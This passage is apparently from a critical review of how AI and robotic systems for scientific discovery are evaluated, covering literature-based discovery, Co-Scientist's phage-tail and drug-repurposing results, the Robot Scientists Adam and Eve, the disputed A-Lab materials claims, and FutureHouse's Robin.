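Time-slicing makes this kind of tuning harder. The developer chooses a cut-off date, gives the program the earlier papers and collects every link it proposes. The answer key is every link that appears in the later papers but not the earlier ones. Precision is the share of the program's proposals that are in the key, and recall is the share of the key that the program proposed. Since nobody has to know the answers in advance, the developer can repeat the test for many starting topics (100 in one evaluation) and compare programs on the same scale. Thilakaratne and colleagues consider it the most objective method in the field.

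However, the answer key is based on what scientists wrote about, so a proposal that nobody pursued counts as wrong. Suppose a program proposes 100 links and ten of them appear in papers over the next five years. Its precision is 10%. If another ten appear in the following five years, its precision doubles although the program has not changed. The other 80 may include good ideas that nobody had the money or curiosity to test, like the two that Smalheiser and Torvik could not interest other scientists in. A program can also score well by pairing popular drugs with common diseases, because these are likely to appear together in some future paper whether or not the drug works.

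The answer key can also count a wrong idea as right. Wren found only five papers that mentioned both Raynaud's and fish oil. Three were about text mining, including Swanson's original article. The fourth was the Albany trial, and the fifth found no significant effect in patients whose Raynaud's accompanied another disease. A test that looks only for two terms in the same paper would have marked the link correct as soon as Swanson published it and counted the negative study as further confirmation.

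Rediscovery tests have the same weakness. Thilakaratne and colleagues list the "discoveries" that developers have used as targets. One is the link between oestrogen and Alzheimer's, which four studies reproduced, although the hormone trials gave no sign that oestrogen prevents dementia. Another is indomethacin for Alzheimer's, which no convincing trial supports. A program that finds these links has matched Smalheiser and Swanson's reading of the literature, and developers count that as a success even where the treatment failed.

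### Leakage from training data

Language models make leakage harder to prevent. If a model was trained on much of the internet, its training data probably included the idea that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's, so a model that proposes the idea may be repeating it. Withholding the later papers during the test does not remove them from the training data. A developer can restrict the test to results published after training ended, but if the model is recent, those results have had only months to appear. More of its good ideas will then count as wrong because nobody has had time to test them. Training a new model only on older text would allow more time for results to appear, but it would cost much more.

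*Kosmos* (2025) describes an AI system that receives a dataset and a research objective, then analyses the data and searches the literature for up to 12 hours. Three of the seven discoveries its developers highlight reproduce findings from preprints or unpublished manuscripts that the system did not access while it was running. This precaution rules out copying through the search tool, but does not by itself rule out learning the findings from training data, which could include any preprint that went online early enough. The dataset may also have hinted at the answers, because scientists who collect data to study a particular question have already narrowed the range of likely answers.

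Keeping the answers unpublished is a stronger defence. In February 2026 mathematicians ran a challenge, First Proof, with ten research problems kept out of print so that no model could have trained on them. Google DeepMind reports that its system Aletheia solved six in the week allowed, the best result. Such a set is fully reliable only once, since later models can train on the published problems and solutions.

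### The phage-tail hypothesis

The best-known test of a language model against an unpublished answer used Co-Scientist, a Google system in which several language-model agents propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. Tiago Costa, a structural biologist at Imperial College London, first asked it an unsolved question about how bacteria begin conjugation, the process by which one bacterium passes DNA directly to another. It returned five hypotheses, and Costa realised that checking even the highest-ranked one would take many months. His colleague José Penadés suggested asking about something their laboratories had already worked out but not published. The two recall this in *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

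They chose a puzzle about phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a head, or capsid, that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches to particular kinds of bacteria. Some bacterial genomes contain stretches of DNA called capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands, or cf-PICIs, which can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. cf-PICIs have the genes to build heads but not tails, so they cannot infect a new cell by themselves, yet they appear in many bacterial species. The researchers gave Co-Scientist a short prompt asking how this happens, which included some background but none of their unpublished data.

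Two days later it returned five hypotheses. Its top-ranked hypothesis was that the heads join tails from different phages, as the Imperial researchers had found. Penadés emailed Google to ask whether the system had seen the unpublished work, and Google replied that it had not, according to Live Science's *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days*.

The two days in that headline cover only the proposal, while the ten years include the experiments, so the contrast is misleading. Penadés says the group discovered the cf-PICI family ten or twelve years ago and had spent a few years studying how it moves between species. Live Science notes that the researchers would still have needed experiments if they had used Co-Scientist from the start, though they thought it would have led them to the hypothesis much sooner.

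Much of the answer was also in print. The background the researchers supplied included their own 2023 paper on the family, Alqurainy, Miguel-Romero and colleagues' *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails*. The paper reports that cf-PICIs make their own small heads, need only tails from phages, and occur in both of the broad groups of bacteria that microbiologists distinguish by cell wall. Its electron microscope images show the small heads attached to the tail of a "helper" phage, one that activates the cf-PICI. Penadés adds that biologists had long known that the tail determines which bacteria a phage can infect and that phages produce spare tails.

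The remaining step was to suggest that the heads could also use tails from phages other than the helper. Imperial College London's *'Microbial piracy' uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections* calls the use of tails from unrelated phages the missing piece. The laboratory's full account, *Chimeric infective particles expand species boundaries in phage-inducible chromosomal island mobilization* (He and colleagues, 2025), says the idea followed from the laboratory's earlier work, which had found cf-PICIs in many species and led the team to hypothesise that the heads could pick up tails from non-helper phages. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) says that the system received "only minimal background information". That may be a fair description of its length, but the 2023 paper had already narrowed the search considerably.

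A mistaken assumption had partly held the laboratory back. Penadés says the group thought for years that whatever left an infected cell was a complete, infective particle, but the heads can leave without tails and attach to loose tails outside the cell. Co-Scientist's answer did not include this step or many of the other new ideas in the laboratory's paper. It did recommend studying two proteins, the adapter and the connector, which the group's genetic experiments had also identified as important. The system reached the right conclusion, but nobody can tell from its answer whether it would have corrected the group's assumption.

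The result is still more impressive than most rediscoveries of the fish oil finding. Co-Scientist ranked the right answer first, so a laboratory working down the list would have tested it first, and there is fairly good evidence that the answer had not leaked directly. The result shows that a language model can draw a short but valuable inference from the relevant papers when experts have helped to select them.

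### Hit rates on new questions

A retrospective test can show that a system's output contains the right answer, but to calculate a hit rate for new hypotheses, researchers would also need to know how many of its other suggestions are right. Co-Scientist also suggested that cf-PICIs might spread by conjugation, and Penadés's group has begun to investigate. If that is correct, a score based only on the known answer would count a second discovery as a mistake. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues, 2025) assesses all five top hypotheses and reports that some opened new lines of research in the laboratories. Until those experiments finish, the list's hit rate could be one in five or considerably higher.

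Even a complete score for that list would cover only one question. A system that solves only one such question in five would still have a 20% chance of getting it right. To estimate a system's success rate with any precision, researchers would need many unpublished answers, chosen before anyone saw how the system performed. Few laboratories have many finished discoveries they are willing to leave unpublished for this purpose.

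Questions with known answers may also be easier than open ones. Each has already been answered with available methods, whereas an open question may depend on a measurement that nobody has made. The person setting a retrospective test also knows which background papers turned out to matter. In addition, scientists often leave failed experiments unpublished. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper that Co-Scientist relies on open-access literature and lacks access to negative results. On a new question, it may therefore propose an idea that another laboratory has already tried and abandoned.

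## Laboratory robots that test their own hypotheses

A program that controls laboratory equipment can test its hypotheses about questions that nobody has answered yet. In a closed-loop laboratory, the program chooses experiments, machines run them, and the results determine the next choice. Ross King and colleagues at Aberystwyth University in Wales built some of the earliest of these systems, which they called Robot Scientists, and used them to study yeast genes and search for drugs. Other groups have since applied the same loop to chemistry and materials.

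### Choosing experiments by cost and information

The first Robot Scientist worked on a problem that biologists had already solved, so its makers could score its answers. Researchers can obtain strains of baker's yeast that each lack one of its roughly 6,000 genes. Some genes carry the instructions for an enzyme (a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction) that the cell needs to make a nutrient. A strain without such a gene grows only if someone adds the nutrient or a substance formed after the missing step, so the additions that restore growth indicate which reaction the missing gene serves. King, Whelan and colleagues (2004), in *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist*, gave the robot's program a logical model of how yeast makes three related amino acids and had the robot rediscover which genes belonged to which reactions.

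The program had to decide which nutrients to add to which strain, and some chemicals cost far more than others. King, Young and colleagues (2005), in *The Robot Scientist Project*, explain how it estimated the total cost of reaching an answer if it began with a particular experiment:

C + M × (p × J₁ + (1 − p) × J₀).

Here C is the price of the experiment, M is the average price of the other experiments, and p is the chance of a positive result, given how likely each hypothesis currently is. J₁ and J₀ are the uncertainty left after a positive or a negative result, which is roughly the number of further yes-or-no experiments needed.

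Suppose eight hypotheses are equally likely and later experiments cost £10 each on average. If the first experiment costs £10 and rules out half of the hypotheses whatever the result, two more experiments are needed, for an expected total of £30. If the first experiment costs £5 but all eight hypotheses predict the same result, it rules out none of them, so three more experiments are needed and the expected total is £35.

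In the laboratory, this strategy cost a third as much as always choosing the cheapest experiment and a hundredth as much as choosing at random. It also did as well as the best human scientists who tried the task. These costs include only chemicals, not the robot or the technician who carried its trays to and from the incubator. About a quarter of the growth readings were unreliable, mostly because the room was not sterile and yeast spread between trays.

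### Adam's cycle of experiments

Adam, the successor, began work at the end of 2005 with hardware priced at £450,000. Its makers wanted it to find something new, so they expanded the model from about ten reactions to most of what biologists knew about yeast metabolism, including some 1,200 genes and 800 chemicals. Adam looked for the genes behind "locally orphan" enzymes, which *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) defines as enzymes that an organism is known to have but whose gene nobody has identified.

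The *Supporting Online Material* to the team's 2009 report describes, from start to finish, the case of an enzyme that yeast uses to make the amino acid lysine. Biologists had studied the enzyme since the 1950s without settling which genes encode it. Adam's software looked up genes for the same enzyme in other organisms and found one, from the rat. It then searched the yeast genome for similar sequences and found three candidate genes. For each candidate, the hypothesis was that the gene encodes the enzyme.

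The program next used its model to deduce predictions from each hypothesis. If a gene encodes the enzyme, a strain without that gene should respond differently from normal yeast to an added chemical from nearby in the same pathway. Adam had three such chemicals in stock. For each test, it put normal yeast and the deletion strain, each with and without the added chemical, in a tray of 96 small wells. It spread 24 copies of each of the four combinations across the tray so that a warm corner or a dry edge would not favour one of them.

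Robot arms moved the trays between incubators and instruments that measured the cloudiness of each well, a proxy for growth. The software fitted curves to these readings and tested whether the deletion strain's response to the chemical differed from that of normal yeast. A clear difference supported the hypothesis, and the program could add the gene to its model before starting another cycle. In this case, the results supported all three candidates.

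Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes in this way, and 18 passed at the usual 5% threshold. If none of the deletions had affected growth in the predicted way, chance would have produced about one pass. But the team counted only 12 of the 18 as new discoveries. Five were already in the scientific literature, which Adam missed because its gene database was incomplete. These rediscoveries showed that the method could find right answers, but a person had to search the literature to learn that they were not new.

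The remaining pass was probably wrong. Adam predicted that a gene called YIL033C encodes glutaminase, an enzyme that breaks down the amino acid glutamine. All 11 chemicals that should have affected a strain without glutaminase did affect the strain lacking this gene, and the p-value was below 0.0001. But other scientists had good evidence that the gene makes part of a protein that regulates other enzymes, which could explain the same growth changes. Adam's model could not represent regulation, so the program could not include this explanation among its hypotheses. Repeating the experiment would only have made the glutaminase conclusion look more certain. The gene may do both jobs, but Adam's growth measurements cannot show whether it does.

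People therefore tested some of the results more directly. They purified the proteins made by the three lysine candidates and measured whether each carried out the reaction. All three did, although a public database already listed one of these genes as encoding the enzyme. So two of the 12 new conclusions were checked directly, and the other ten rested on growth curves.

### What made Adam's tests cheap

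Adam could start up to 1,000 experiments a day because its makers had chosen a question that suited a machine. Each hypothesis paired one gene with one enzyme, so the program could list the candidates without interpreting vague claims. It then used the model to deduce a prediction for each pair. Yeast also grows quickly, and an instrument can measure its growth from outside the well. A typical experiment took four days and nobody had to watch it, but the team advised keeping a technician nearby because the system broke down easily.

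Much of the work came before the first experiment. Biologists had spent decades working out yeast metabolism, and others had made the thousands of deletion strains. The team took more than six months just to specify the hardware. After that, testing another hypothesis took little extra work, provided it was also about a yeast gene and an enzyme. The program's narrow vocabulary made testing easy, but it also explains the glutaminase error, because the program could not represent the rival explanation or design an experiment to test it.

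### Eve and malaria drugs

Eve, the next Robot Scientist, searched for drugs to treat malaria and other tropical diseases. Drug companies usually begin by testing every compound in a large collection with an assay, a standard laboratory test that measures one biological or chemical effect. Because few compounds work, many of those that pass, called hits, are false positives. Williams, Bilsland and colleagues (2015), in *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs*, describe how Eve retested its hits at several doses, then used machine learning to predict which untested compounds were likely to work.

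Eve's assays used yeast to stand in for both the parasite and the patient. The team replaced a yeast enzyme called DHFR with the version from a malaria parasite in one strain and the human version in another. A promising compound slows the first strain but not the second, which makes it less likely to be a general poison, though it could still harm people by acting on something other than DHFR. Each new assay took about one person-month to build and cost roughly $15,000, and Eve could test more than 10,000 compounds a day.

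Testing only the most promising compounds saves money but can miss a good drug. Williams and colleagues therefore calculated the benefit of selective screening as the money saved on untested compounds, minus the value of any missed hits and the cost of the extra rounds of learning. In one example, the greatest benefit came from testing between a third and a half of Eve's library of about 14,400 compounds. Selective screening was most beneficial when compounds were expensive relative to the value of a missed hit and when Eve could test the selected compounds quickly. Williams and colleagues expect larger savings from larger libraries, assuming hits are equally common in them.

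These figures come from a retrospective test. Comparing the strategies properly would have taken thousands of rounds, so the team screened the whole library and then simulated what would have happened if Eve had stopped early. This is a reasonable comparison, but it doesn't show that a laboratory would save as much on a new disease. Early screening is also a small part of the cost of a new drug. Williams and colleagues accept this, but reply that failures in late trials are much harder to prevent because human biology is so complex. That is a good reason to automate screening first, but doing so doesn't make the most expensive checks any cheaper.

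Much work remained on the malaria leads. One was TNP-470, which other researchers had investigated as a cancer drug. In a follow-up test on the purified enzymes, it blocked DHFR from the parasite *Plasmodium vivax* at about one-thousandth of the concentration needed to block the human enzyme. Other scientists had already found that TNP-470 could slow a related malaria parasite, including in mice, by acting on a different enzyme. Eve had found a second way this known antimalarial compound might work.

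The other lead was triclosan, an antimicrobial ingredient of some toothpastes, which *Automating the practice of science* describes as Eve's most significant discovery. In *Plasmodium dihydrofolate reductase is a second enzyme target*, Bilsland, van Vliet and colleagues (2018) again linked triclosan to DHFR. By 2026 researchers were trying it as a coating that mosquitoes pick up through their feet. *Contact-mediated triclosan delivery for transmission blocking of Plasmodium in Anopheles stephensi* reports that the highest doses cut the number of parasite cysts in the insects by more than 86%. That could one day help stop mosquitoes spreading malaria, but it is not evidence that triclosan would cure a patient.

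### Retesting the breast cancer literature

A robot can also test published claims. Roper, Abdel-Rehim and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the reproducibility and robustness of the cancer biology literature by robot*, used software to search breast cancer papers for simple statements that a drug raises or lowers a gene's activity. They selected 74 of medical interest that they could test with available compounds. Two teams then used Eve, months apart in the same laboratory, to measure each drug's effect in two standard lines of breast cancer cells. Eve did not choose the experiments this time, and people did some steps by hand.

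| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Full papers on breast cancer | 12,260 |
| Statements that the software found in them | 35,925 |
| Statements tested with Eve | 74 |
| Statements for which gene activity changed significantly | 43 |
| Statements for which the change also matched the published claim | 22 |

Roper and colleagues call the 43 statements "repeatable", which makes the result sound better than it is. A statement qualified if either team found a significant change in either cell line, even in the opposite direction to the published one, as happened for about a third of the 43. The figure of 22 is more informative. Eve found the published effect in the original paper's cell line in six of these cases and in a different cell line in the other 16.

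Some of the 22 may also be false positives, because with two teams and two cell lines, each statement had up to four chances to pass. If none of the drugs had any effect, up to seven of the 74 statements would still be expected to match the published direction by chance. The only result that both teams found in both cell lines was that the cancer drug vorinostat lowers the activity of a gene called CCND1.

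The failures are even harder to interpret. Cell lines change as laboratories grow them, so two laboratories may be testing different cells under the same name. The original experiment may have measured a protein where Eve measured the gene's activity. The software could also misread a paper. It extracted the claim that the drug etoposide raises the activity of the gene p53, but human readers found that the paper was about a variant form of p53. Both teams measured a significant fall in both cell lines, but these four consistent results did not refute the paper, because it had made a different claim.

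The 74 tests took about 18 months. Roper and colleagues estimate that a more automated laboratory could test all the remaining statements in five years for about $10 million, or $278 each. They contrast this with a project that repeated cancer experiments by hand for $52,574 per paper. The comparison overstates Eve's cost advantage, because the manual project reproduced the main results of each paper and corresponded with the original scientists, whereas Eve would measure one drug's effect on one gene. The $278 also covers very little of the reading needed to find out why a result differed, though the team thinks its budget could pay for experts to review the statements beforehand.

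### The A-Lab and its 41 new materials

The most disputed claim for a closed-loop laboratory came from a group at Berkeley in November 2023. The original abstract of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* reported that a robotic system, the A-Lab, had made 41 novel compounds from a list of 58 targets in 17 days. The targets came from databases of materials that computer calculations predict to be stable. If the claim had been right, robots could have started making hundreds of these predicted materials a year.

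*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023, corrected version) describes how the A-Lab works. For each target material, a machine-learning model proposes up to five recipes based on published methods for similar materials. Robots mix the powders, heat them in a furnace, grind the product and measure how it scatters X-rays. Other models analyze the pattern to estimate how much of the target is present. If the target makes up less than half of the sample, the program uses data on the intermediate reactions to choose another recipe. The A-Lab tried 353 recipes, about 21 a day, and 30% of them produced their target.

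The weak point was the interpretation of the X-ray data. Each crystal scatters X-rays at characteristic angles. In a procedure called Rietveld refinement, chemists identify a powder by adjusting a model crystal until its calculated pattern fits the measured one. A good fit shows that the model is possible, but other crystals may fit equally well. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined all 43 claimed materials (the 41, plus two that the robots had made with human help) and concluded that none was new.

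Leeman and colleagues objected mainly that the A-Lab's software had probably mistaken known, disordered materials for new, ordered ones. The databases describe every predicted material as perfectly ordered, with each element in its own fixed positions. In real crystals, two elements often share the same positions at random, as sodium and potassium do when their chlorides mix. The ordered and disordered forms can have almost identical X-ray patterns, especially if the two elements have similar numbers of electrons. Leeman and colleagues judged that about two thirds of the A-Lab's successes were probably disordered materials that chemists already knew.

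The software had also accepted some poor fits, and in other samples a mixture of known compounds fit the pattern better than the target did. An ordered crystal is usually less symmetrical than its disordered form, so its model has more numbers to adjust and can fit the data a little better even when it is wrong. The A-Lab had mainly looked for evidence that its target was there, but Leeman and colleagues argue that anyone who claims a new material should first try to explain the sample using every known compound that the ingredients could have formed.

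In *Author Correction*, published about two years after the original article, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues conceded part of the criticism. They said that "new" had meant new to the laboratory's software, not necessarily new to science. After rereading the patterns by hand, they stood by 36 successes and classed four others as inconclusive. They removed another compound because it had been in the software's training data by mistake. The corrected article also counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, and its title no longer contains the word "novel".

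The two sides are now closer in their views than in their numbers. The A-Lab can probably make many of the compounds on its list, or close relatives of them, without human help, and that is an achievement in robotics. But a chemist who wanted new materials would have little use for a disordered form that was already in the literature, and the correction does not rebut the evidence that most of the products were such forms.

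Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues at the University of Florida have since tested similar predictions by hand, using a stricter standard. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026), they melted together the ingredients for 34 predicted compounds and compared ordered and disordered explanations for each result. Three samples formed a predicted ordered structure that nobody had reported, and a fourth formed an unreported structure that differed from the prediction. Ten others formed disordered structures related to the target.

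| Test | What counted as a success | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| A-Lab, original article | A compound described as novel | 41 of 58 |
| Leeman and colleagues' reanalysis | A material new to science | 0 of 43 |
| A-Lab, corrected article | The target, either ordered or partly disordered | 36 of 57 |
| Di Gianluca and colleagues | A predicted ordered structure of an unreported compound | 3 of 34 |

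The Florida results do not prove that the other compounds are impossible to make, since a different method might succeed. The success rate also depends heavily on which predictions chemists choose to test. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe one earlier group that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds from a well-understood chemical family, and another that made none of 15 in a different family.

Even careful chemists can have trouble establishing that a compound is new. Three of the Florida group's products turned out to be known compounds, which the group discovered only in a later, more thorough literature search. One was in the standard database of known crystals, but the prediction database still labelled it "theoretical". The group did find a quick way to avoid some failures. A program that estimates the chance of disorder from a compound's formula had put that chance above 50% for most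 of the ten disordered materials, so a chemist could have dropped them before melting anything.

### Language models in the loop

Language models have since taken over some of the planning in such laboratories. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Coscientist, a 2023 system unrelated to Google's Co-Scientist. Its language models searched the web and equipment manuals, wrote code, and designed and carried out chemistry experiments on automated equipment. King argues that machines can already do each separate part of science, and that the remaining problem is to join the parts. King has spent more than two decades building such systems and may be inclined to optimism, but the record since Adam supports the claim that machines can run experiments.

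Unlike Adam, a language model can propose an explanation in ordinary words that no one wrote into a model beforehand. It might well have suggested that YIL033C regulates other enzymes. But Adam's hypotheses took little effort to check partly because the program could deduce exactly what each one predicted. When a hypothesis is written in prose, someone has to decide which measurement would count against it. If a language model decides, it may repeat the mistake that produced the hypothesis.

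In *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, a review of automated laboratories, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish a laboratory's ability to carry out the intended experiment, to choose a useful next experiment, and to produce a record that supports its conclusion. A laboratory may improve at the first two without improving at the third. King remarks that nature does not set out to deceive the experimenter, but an unexpected reading can still come from the sample, a drifting instrument or a fault in the measurement, and the program may be unable to identify the source.

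Automation has reduced the work of running experiments far more than the work of interpreting their results. Xu and colleagues recommend that laboratories report the numbers of experiments attempted, valid experiments and confirmed claims separately, instead of a single figure for speedup. The A-Lab's 353 recipes in 17 days would then appear next to its count of new materials, which Leeman and colleagues put at zero. More furnaces would let the lab try more recipes, but to confirm new materials, chemists would have to compare each product with the known materials it might be, just as Adam's makers had to purify proteins to check the program's conclusion from a growth curve.

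## Bench experiments on hypotheses from language models

Few biology laboratories have a robot scientist, so when a language model suggests a treatment, people usually decide whether to test it and then run the experiment by hand. On 19 May 2026, *Nature* published papers on two systems whose suggestions had been tested this way. Co-Scientist is the Google system that proposed the phage-tail hypothesis, and Robin is from FutureHouse, a non-profit in San Francisco. Both suggested existing drugs for diseases they were not already used to treat, and some of those drugs had the intended effect on cells in a dish.

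### How Co-Scientist ranks its hypotheses

A scientist gives Co-Scientist a research goal and any constraints in ordinary language. Six kinds of agent, all based on Google's Gemini model but with different instructions, work on it under a supervisor agent that divides up the computing time. One searches the literature and drafts hypotheses, sometimes by simulating a debate among experts. Another discards obviously weak drafts, then checks the rest against published papers and breaks them into assumptions it can examine one at a time.

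A third agent runs a tournament. Each new hypothesis starts with an Elo rating of 1,200, a score borrowed from chess. The agent compares hypotheses in pairs, and ratings go up with wins and down with losses. Under the standard Elo formula, the chance that hypothesis A beats hypothesis B is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are their ratings, so a lead of 200 points means winning about 76% of the time. The leading hypotheses meet in simulated debates of several turns, and the others get a single comparison. The remaining agents group similar ideas, rewrite or combine the best ones, and summarise common criticisms, which the system adds to every agent's instructions for the next round.

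This loop includes no experiments, so a high rating means only that a language model preferred the argument. Gottweis and colleagues found that ratings kept rising across 203 research goals as the system spent more computing time. The ideas may have improved, or they may have come to suit the judging model better. Rankings by human experts only mildly support the first explanation. On 11 goals, the experts ranked Co-Scientist's output against that of three other models, and it had the best average rank, at 2.36 compared with the 2.5 expected from random ranking. Gottweis and colleagues say this evaluation was too small for reliable conclusions.

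They therefore relied on laboratory tests, in which experts guided the system and chose which of its suggestions to pursue.

### Drugs for liver fibrosis

Long-term injury from hepatitis, alcohol or fatty liver disease can cause scar tissue to build up in the liver, a condition called fibrosis. Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford University, asked Co-Scientist how epigenomic changes, which affect gene activity without altering the DNA sequence, might contribute to fibrosis. By limiting the question to these changes, he excluded most possible treatments before the system began.

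Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) report in *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* that Co-Scientist recommended blocking any of three epigenomic targets: histone deacetylases (HDACs), which make DNA pack more tightly; DNMT1, which attaches chemical marks to DNA; and BRD4, which helps cells read their genes. For comparison, Peltz reviewed the literature and chose two others, EZH2 and SMARCA2/4.

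The team tested the drugs on organoids, small clusters of human cells that develop some of the structure of an organ. They grew the organoids from stem cells engineered to fluoresce when a collagen gene was active, because collagen is the main material of scars. On day 13 they added TGFβ, a signalling protein that provokes scarring (fibrosis), alone or with a drug. They tracked the fluorescence and the number of cells until day 25. Untreated organoids provided a baseline for normal growth, and tests of three drugs already known to prevent fibrosis confirmed that the method could detect an effective drug.

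Vorinostat, an HDAC inhibitor approved in the US as a cancer drug, prevented scarring at 1 micromolar. So did three BRD4 inhibitors at 1 or 2 micromolar. None of the four was toxic to the organoids at these doses. The DNMT1 drug did not prevent scarring and killed cells. Neither drug aimed at Peltz's targets reduced scarring.

Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026) compares Co-Scientist's three targets, two of which worked, with Peltz's two, neither of which did. The comparison is much too small to show that Co-Scientist chose better. If two of the five targets were going to work whoever picked them, both would be Co-Scientist's by chance 30% of the time (three of the ten possible pairs). Even if all three of Co-Scientist's targets had worked and neither of Peltz's had, the same calculation would give 10%. Counting drugs makes the result look stronger,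 since four of Co-Scientist's five worked, and all four successes would be Co-Scientist's by chance only 14% of the time. But three of those four drugs block the same protein, so they are hardly separate successes.

Both successful drug classes also had earlier support. In the 2015 paper *BRD4 is a novel therapeutic target for liver fibrosis*, Ning Ding, Ronald Evans and colleagues reported that JQ1, one of the three BRD4 inhibitors in the Stanford test, could prevent and even reverse liver scarring in mice. Guan and colleagues cite studies in which vorinostat suppressed scar-forming liver cells in a dish and reduced fibrosis in rodents, yet they write that nobody had previously considered it as a treatment for liver fibrosis. Google DeepMind says that only a handful of papers had linked one of the drugs to the disease, which is a fair description of vorinostat. Finding those papers was useful,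 but the idea that HDAC and BRD4 inhibitors might treat fibrosis had already been published.

Peltz's choice of EZH2 also had published support, because EZH2 inhibitors had reduced liver fibrosis in two mouse models. The inhibitors may have failed in the organoids because the mouse results do not apply to human tissue, or because the organoids lack something the drugs need, such as immune cells, which are important in many liver diseases. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. The team also added each drug at the same time as TGFβ, so they tested whether the drugs prevented fibrosis, whereas doctors usually diagnose it after scars have formed.

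Google DeepMind also highlights the finding that vorinostat blocked 91% of "a damage response". TGFβ changed the accessibility of the DNA around 636 genes, and the figure means that vorinostat reduced the number of these changes by 91%. A BRD4 inhibitor reduced the number by only 43% and still prevented scarring, so the percentage is a poor guide to how well a drug works, even in the organoids.

### Drugs for leukaemia

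Gottweis and colleagues also looked for treatments for acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. They had Co-Scientist search a list of 2,300 approved drugs for possible uses against 34 types of cancer. Oncologists then reviewed 30 of its top-ranked candidates for leukaemia and picked five to test in the laboratory.

The researchers exposed cells to each drug at a range of doses and calculated its IC50, the concentration that inhibits growth by half. They used four leukaemia cell lines from different subtypes of the disease and, as a control, a line of non-leukaemic blood cells called TK6. Three of the five drugs worked: binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin. Binimetinib, a melanoma drug, had an IC50 as low as 2 nanomolar in three of the four leukaemia lines and a much higher one in the control.

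Two of these three successes show how much a cell test can miss. Doctors had already given binimetinib to leukaemia patients in a phase 2 trial, where it did little for people whose cancer had returned or resisted treatment. Co-Scientist suggested using it earlier in the disease, an idea the cell experiments could not test. Bayer withdrew cerivastatin, a cholesterol drug, from sale in 2001 after patients died from a breakdown of muscle tissue.

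In a second round, the team asked for drugs with no published evidence against leukaemia and gave the system no expert feedback, though experts again chose which three candidates to test. Nanvuranlat and leflunomide had little effect. The third, KIRA6, blocks the protein IRE1α, which helps cells cope with stress. Its results varied widely between cell lines.

| Cell line | IC50 of KIRA6 (nanomolar) |
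|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 |
| TK6 (control) | 180 |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold difference between KG-1a and the control. But KIRA6 was five to ten times less potent in HL-60 and MOLM-13 than in the control, so a dose that halved the growth of those leukaemia cells would harm the control cells more. KIRA6 is also an experimental compound, so it lacks the record of safe use in people that makes existing drugs attractive for repurposing.

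The team also tested seven drug combinations in two of the cell lines. In MOLM-13, most were synergistic, meaning the drugs had a greater effect together than their separate effects would predict. In KG-1a, some combinations were synergistic, but in others the drugs interfered with each other.

### Robin and macular degeneration

Robin went further than Co-Scientist by choosing the laboratory test as well as the drugs, and by analysing the results. FutureHouse applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. The disease damages the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells at the back of the eye. These cells engulf and digest the worn-out tips of the light-sensing cells, a process called phagocytosis.

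In *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025), the system was given only the name of the disease. It reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms that might cause the disease, each with a matching cell test. A language model compared the proposals in pairs and ranked them. The top-ranked proposal was to increase phagocytosis in the pigment cells. Robin then reviewed about 400 more papers, proposed 30 existing drugs and ranked them the same way.

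The human team tested the top five on ARPE-19 cells, a standard laboratory line of pigment cells. They treated the cells with a drug for an hour, added beads that glow once swallowed, waited three hours and measured each cell's glow. Robin's data-analysis agent, Finch, compared the results with those from cells given only the solvent. Y-27632, a laboratory compound that blocks an enzyme called ROCK, increased phagocytosis. Robin then suggested measuring how Y-27632 changed gene activity, and this experiment showed a threefold rise in *ABCA1*, a gene that helps cells export fats.

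Given the first results, Robin proposed more drugs, and the team tested ten. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors in Japan already prescribe as an eye drop for glaucoma. Finch calculated that ripasudil had increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold, but a scientist who analysed the same data calculated a 1.75-fold increase.

Both analyses found an increase, but their estimates of its size differed fourfold, which is serious in a paper that presents automated analysis as one of its advances. Ghareeb and colleagues describe the two methods as similar, except that the scientist also subtracted background light. The background light was minimal, so subtracting it can't explain the gap. Analysts have to decide which signals come from live, single cells, and Finch could make different decisions each time it ran, so the team had it repeat an analysis up to ten times and looked for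 a consensus. Repetition reduces random variation but would not correct a mistake that Finch made every time.

The claim that ripasudil outperformed Y-27632 is even weaker. The researchers tested each drug at the highest concentration they found proposed in the literature, 100 micromolar for ripasudil and 20 micromolar for Y-27632. Ghareeb and colleagues accept that a definitive comparison would need more doses and longer exposure.

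Robin's hit rate is also hard to calculate. The text of the preprint describes 15 candidates, but its list of doses covers 20, counting one combination as a single candidate. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) says that the first round included ten candidates instead of five. If 20 useless drugs each had a 5% chance of passing, one would pass on average.

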